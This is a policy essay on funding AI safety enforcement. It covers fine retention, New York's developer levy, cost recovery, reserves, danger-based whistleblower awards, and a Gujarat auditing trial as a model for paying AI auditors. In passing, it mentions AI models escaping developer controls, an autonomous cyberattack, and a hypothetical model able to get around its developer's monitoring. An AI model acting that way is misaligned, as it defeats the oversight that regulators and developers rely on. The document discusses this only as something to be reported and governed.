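Fining developers for breaking their own safety commitments gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that promises twelve tests and runs ten has broken the law, but it might have complied by running only two if it had promised just "appropriate testing." The quarterly summaries have the same weakness, because developers have to summarize only the assessments they choose to make. LawAI warns that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

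The benefit of paperwork therefore depends on someone reading it and asking what is missing. The AI Office did this when it decided that OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents weren't good enough. Funding a regulator from fines rewards only the part of this work that ends in a penalty. A regulator short of money would have good reason to check that every report had arrived on time, but much less reason to spend a month studying a worrying report that was complete and on time. Cohen and colleagues warn that even agencies acting in good faith may prefer "quick symbolic wins" to slower, more meaningful enforcement.

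LawAI's recommendations for California would reduce some of these gaps. Developers would have to report an autonomous cyberattack or an escape from their controls whether or not anyone was hurt, which would clearly cover events like the Hugging Face attack. The recommendations would also give the state power to demand records and testimony, and require quarterly reports on risks that have not yet caused an incident. Developers would have to report near misses and anything else they considered important to public safety. The state could easily penalize a missing quarterly report, but penalizing an undisclosed near miss would remain difficult because the state would first have to learn that it had happened. To enforce the broader duty to report anything a developer considered important, the state would also have to show what the developer believed at the time.

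## Ways to fund AI enforcement that weaken the incentive

The best argument for letting a regulator keep its fines is that legislatures often pass a law and then give the regulator too little money to enforce it. The American medical privacy office lost 45% of its enforcement staff because of flat budgets and inflation. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, little more than three months before its law takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). AI companies can afford to lobby for a weak regulator, and cutting a regulator's grant attracts less attention than repealing its law. A regulator with its own income would be harder to weaken this way.

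A fine spares taxpayers just as much when it goes to the treasury as when the agency keeps it, so penalty retention is not needed to make offenders, rather than taxpayers, pay for enforcement, as supporters also want. Retention adds only a promise that the money will reach the enforcer. The legislature can cancel that promise by cutting the agency's grant, as American counties cut police funding when police seized more property. Fines also come too late to start an agency, which has to hire investigators before it can win a case.

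Any alternative therefore has to supply enough steady money without making some violations worth more to the regulator than others.

### Fines to the treasury

If the legislature funds the regulator and takes all the fines, the regulator gains no money from pursuing either a missing safety plan or thin testing, so its budget gives it no reason to favor one over the other. Studies of American police suggest that who keeps the money affects enforcement. When local governments ran short of money, drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people fell where police couldn't keep seized property and held steady where they could. The drawback is that enforcement without its own income may shrink when money is tight, as those arrests did where police couldn't keep the property.

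A general fund doesn't always remove the incentive. In Ferguson, city officials controlled both the fund and the police, and they pressed for more tickets. Makowsky (2019), in *A Proposal to End Regressive Taxation through Law Enforcement*, proposes that each town send its fines and forfeitures to the state, which would divide them among all its towns by population. In a state of 6 million people, a town of 20,000 that collected an extra $1 million would get back about $3,300. Another of Makowsky's proposals would give the money to low-income households, so that no government gained from it.

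For AI, these ideas matter most in a small state with several large developers, where one fine could noticeably help the state budget. Rebating the fine money to residents would stop the state's leaders from relying on the next fine.

Governments that already depend on fines would resist losing them, and the police reforms tried so far haven't shown whether officers go back to investigating serious crime once the fine revenue stops. A tax-funded regulator may still seek record fines and easy wins for the publicity.

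### A levy on every large developer

New York will fund the office that administers the RAISE Act through a levy on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Starting on January 1, 2027, the Department of Financial Services will divide the cost of administering the law among these developers, under a section of the act titled *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026). A developer must register and pay its share before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the levy was a late addition to the bill, and California's law has no such levy.

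If AI developers, rather than taxpayers, fund the office through a fixed levy, it will receive the same amount whether it finds ten violations or none. It can spend a month investigating a worrying report even if no rule was broken. Law-abiding developers pay too because their models also need checking, though this may seem unfair.

Relying on a few companies for funding also carries risks. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and twelve developers pay equal shares, $500,000 each. (The shares are "pro rata" under the statute, which gives no formula.) If one developer left New York, the other eleven would each owe about $545,000. The office would lose no money, because the levy recovers its costs however many companies remain, but each departure would give the remaining companies more reason to lobby for a smaller office.

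A levy set as a percentage of sales would be riskier, because a regulator that kept a developer's new model off the market might lose some of its own income. At 0.01%, a developer with $30 billion in sales would pay $3 million, half of this office's budget. Recovering costs, as New York does, avoids this risk.

Legislators can also spend levy money on other things. A New York bill, described in LegiList's *S 2519* (2025), would restrict the Department of Financial Services' existing levies to the department's own operating expenses, which suggests the bill's sponsor thinks some of the money goes elsewhere. The bill was still in committee in January 2026. Under the RAISE Act, the levy is for the cost of administering the act, but a later legislature could change that.

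A federal challenge could end the funding arrangement altogether. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the law firm DWT thinks New York's and California's laws could be prime targets (DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). If a court struck down the whole act, the levy would end too.

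The levy also funds only part of the enforcement system. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the office reads incident reports and writes rules, but the attorney general sues for the main penalties. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI unit for this work, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If the attorney general could keep part of those penalties, the unit would still have a reason to prefer lucrative cases, even though the office that sends it reports would not.

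### Keeping only the cost of a case

A regulator that keeps only enough of a fine to cover its legal costs can't profit from winning a case. Britain's data protection regulator works roughly this way.

This rule doesn't quite remove the preference for easy cases, because the regulator recovers its costs only when it wins. In the example of the missing plan and the thin testing, suppose again that a staff day costs $1,000. If the regulator has a 90% chance of recovering that money in the missing-plan case and a 10% chance in the thin-testing case, its expected income per staff day is $900 for the missing plan and $100 for the thin testing.

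| Rule | Missing safety plan | Thin testing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Regulator keeps the whole fine | $9,000 | $500 |
| Regulator keeps its costs if it wins | $900 | $100 |
| Fines go to the treasury | $0 | $0 |

The cap reduces the advantage of the easy case from $8,500 to $800 per staff day. To remove the rest, the legislature could let the regulator recover its costs from a fund of past fines, whether it won or lost. The regulator would then have less reason to economize, so someone would have to check its bills.

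A rule limited to litigation costs also would not fund any work outside lawsuits. The regulator would need other money to study incident reports, test models or warn a developer before anything went wrong.

### A reserve for lean years

A regulator that is about to lay people off may take whatever fines it can collect quickly. It will face less of this pressure if it saves fines from good years in a reserve for bad ones.

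Suppose a fine-funded regulator costs $10 million a year, collects nothing for three years and then wins $60 million. Without savings, it would close before the win. A $30 million reserve would cover its costs for those three years.

The withdrawal rule determines how much financial incentive remains. If the regulator can spend a tenth of the reserve each year, an extra $1 million fine gives it $100,000 in the first year, $90,000 in the second, and about $344,000 over four years. A director who expected to stay for four years would therefore see only about a third of the benefit of ordinary retention. The regulator would still get the rest of the money, but under later directors.

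Alternatively, fines could go into a reserve from which the regulator withdraws a fixed $10 million a year, with any balance above $30 million going to the treasury. An extra fine would then bring the regulator no money when the reserve was full, but when it was nearly empty, the regulator would want the money almost as much as if it had no reserve. The size of the reserve should also depend on how much the regulator expects to spend, which it does not under the CFTC's rule for its whistleblower fund.

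A new regulator has no past fines to save, so someone else has to supply the first $30 million. A legislature short of money may also be tempted to take a large, idle balance. A reserve is therefore most useful alongside another source of funding.

### Paying whistleblowers according to the danger

Bounties present a different problem from agency budgets, because an award set as a percentage of the penalty depends on the size of the fine rather than the harm. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million whether a developer files a report late or breaks an important promise about its safeguards. Suppose an employee who exposed either violation would receive 20% of the fine. If the late report had a 90% chance of drawing the maximum fine and the weak safeguards had a 10% chance, the expected awards would be $180,000 and $20,000. Yet in the earlier example, fixing the safeguards averted 500 times as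 much harm.

A regulator could instead pay informants according to how serious the risk was. It might offer $20,000 for information about a minor danger and $2 million for information about a potentially catastrophic one. It would pay once it had confirmed the information, whether or not it won a case or collected a fine.

Basing awards on danger would make it possible to reward prevention. Suppose an engineer reports that a model due for release next week can get around its developer's monitoring. The regulator calls the company, which delays the release and fixes the problem. Nobody has broken a law, so the engineer would get nothing from a bounty based on penalties. An award based on the danger could pay the full $2 million, and the engineer would have no reason to wait for an accident before reporting.

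Software companies do something similar when they pay outsiders who find security flaws, and pay more for serious ones. A company can usually confirm a flaw by reproducing it, but an industry-wide decline in testing is much harder to confirm, and the regulator might have to judge the danger of an accident that never happened. Employees would have a reason to exaggerate, and might appeal if they were disappointed. Using a few fixed payment levels would leave less to argue about than basing each payment on a precise estimate of the harm.

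The awards also need funding when no one pays a fine. Three awards of $2 million each would cost $6 million, as much as the entire office in the levy example. A levy or an appropriation could cover the awards if the legislature capped the yearly total, but the regulator might then have to delay or reduce payments in a year with many awards.

No large program seems to have tested this kind of award for AI dangers, so the case for it rests mainly on the known faults of percentage awards.

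### Protecting work that brings in no money

Steady funding doesn't guarantee that a regulator will spend it on diffuse risks. New York City's air inspectors kept none of the idling fines, yet complaints about idling trucks took up 65% of their time. A legislature can limit how much complaints displace other work by setting aside money that the regulator may spend only on audits and research.

The law might reserve some investigators, say five of 25, for inspecting randomly chosen developers, running independent tests and studying reports that reveal no obvious violation. The regulator could not reassign those five to easy cases, however many there were. Random inspections would also show how common weak testing was, which the regulator could not learn from tips and lawsuits because they depend on what people happen to notice.

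This approach fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument that rewarding measurable tasks draws effort away from unmeasured ones. But a legislature can protect the budget more easily than the work itself, since managers might label routine paperwork checks as "audits" or give the research jobs to their weakest staff. Five may also be the wrong number, and a fixed quota could keep experts out of an urgent investigation. The law could allow exceptions in an emergency, provided the regulator had to report them.

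Some of the pressure to raise money comes from knowing how much the agency has left. The legislature could therefore separate the people who choose cases from the people who manage the fund, so that investigators wouldn't see the balance and fund managers would have no say in settlements.

Dividing enforcement and finance between separate institutions protects better against the revenue incentive than dividing them between officials in the same one. In Ferguson, the finance director and police chief had separate jobs, but both answered to a city manager who wanted revenue. New York's AI office is separate from the attorney general, and the office's levy doesn't depend on the attorney general's lawsuits.

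The split makes information less likely to reach the attorney general. The RAISE Act requires the office to consider sending incident reports to the attorney general, but not to send them. An office that wanted good relations with the companies it oversees might keep a troubling report to itself. The legislature could require the office to send reports of serious incidents without giving it a share of any penalty.

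### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on paying people to find violations without rewarding them for penalties comes from India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor known for leniency could attract more business.

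In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 factories, about half of which stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool.
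- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900 at the time), while factories under the old system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees. The old price was less than the cost of a proper audit, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

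Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and other particles in their smoke. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to look legal but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

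The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty factories under the old system reduces the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those extreme readings were real.

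The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonuses began, so the bonuses probably helped. Like the vigilant incentives in the model of AI regulators, the bonuses made it costly for an auditor to miss a problem. They paid as much for an accurate report on a clean factory as for one on a dirty factory, whereas a bounty would have paid only for the latter.

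Gujarat's regulator reformed its audit system in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The new rules include random assignment and accuracy checks (J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*). The regulator also acted on advice to set auditors' fees in advance (3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*). Research funds financed the trial's central pool, so a permanent version needs another source of money, such as a levy on the factories.

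### Who should pay AI companies' auditors?

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an outside safety auditor by December 31, 2026. The commitment is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories once did.

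An auditor paid by the company it audits would have a reason to please that company. A strict auditor might lose a contract worth millions of dollars, and there are only six such clients. The companies may still want honest audits, to reassure customers or to find problems before they cause an accident, but wanting them may not be enough. Gujarat's regulator also had a use for accurate reports, and it received false ones for years.

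A system closer to the trial would have all six companies pay into one fund. If each paid $5 million a year, the fund would have $30 million annually. A government body would set the fees and randomly assign each company an auditor from a list of qualified ones. A second team would then repeat some of the tests without telling the auditor in advance which ones. Because the fund would collect the same amount whatever the auditors found, they would have no reason to hide violations or to seek out those with large fines.

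Random assignment would be harder with AI companies than with factories. Few organizations have the skills to audit a frontier model, and some may work for or compete with one of the six companies. Companies would also worry about an auditor they didn't choose seeing their trade secrets. The assigning body could exclude auditors with conflicts of interest and draw from the rest, but if very few remained, the draw might not be very random.

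Accuracy bonuses only work for findings that a second team can check. That team could retest whether a model's safeguards stopped a particular set of attacks, much as Gujarat's engineers remeasured smoke, but it would struggle to score an auditor's opinion on whether a company had tested its model enough. If the bonus covered only repeatable tests, auditors might spend too little time forming that opinion, so a flat fee may be better for this part of the work.

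The factories also had more reason than AI companies to care about a bad report. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the utilities of nearly 10% of the factories that submitted audits. The AI companies' commitments carry no such penalties, so honest auditors might reveal dangers that companies could leave unfixed, unless the reports became public or a regulator had the power to act on them.

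New York's RAISE Act at first required large developers to hire outside auditors, but MultiState notes that lawmakers removed the requirement and that California's law doesn't have one either. New York could restore the requirement and pay the auditors from the levy that every large developer will owe from January 2027, whether or not it has broken the rules.

Several of these methods would work better together. For instance, a levy could pay for whistleblower awards when there is no fine, and a protected budget could stop easy cases from using up the levy.

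| Option | What it improves | Evidence | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax funding, with fines going to the treasury | No case raises the regulator's budget | Police studies suggest that keeping the money affects arrests | Legislators may provide too little; publicity still favors big fines and easy wins |
| Levy on all large developers | Income doesn't depend on finding violations | Follows from how the levy works; New York's begins in 2027 | A few companies pay for everything and may lobby for a weak regulator |
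| Keeping only litigation costs | The regulator can't profit from a case | British regulators use versions of it; no direct test of its effect on case choice | Easy wins still recover costs more often |
| Reserve | Less need for quick fines in lean years | Mostly reasoning from unstable funds | Needs starting money; legislators may take the balance |
| Awards based on danger | Whistleblowers can earn money without a large fine, or any fine | Software firms do this for security flaws; little evidence for AI | Danger is hard to judge, and awards need separate funding |
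| Protected budget for audits and research | Easy cases can't take all the staff | Fits economic theory and New York City's experience with idling complaints | Managers can relabel routine work or assign weak staff |
| Separate case selection and fund management | Investigators feel less pressure to raise money | Ferguson shows how the pressure can spread | Shared bosses can undo it, and information may not reach investigators |
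| Pooled pay and random assignment for auditors | Auditors don't need to please the companies they check | Randomized trial in Gujarat, as part of a package | Few qualified AI auditors, and some judgments are hard to check |
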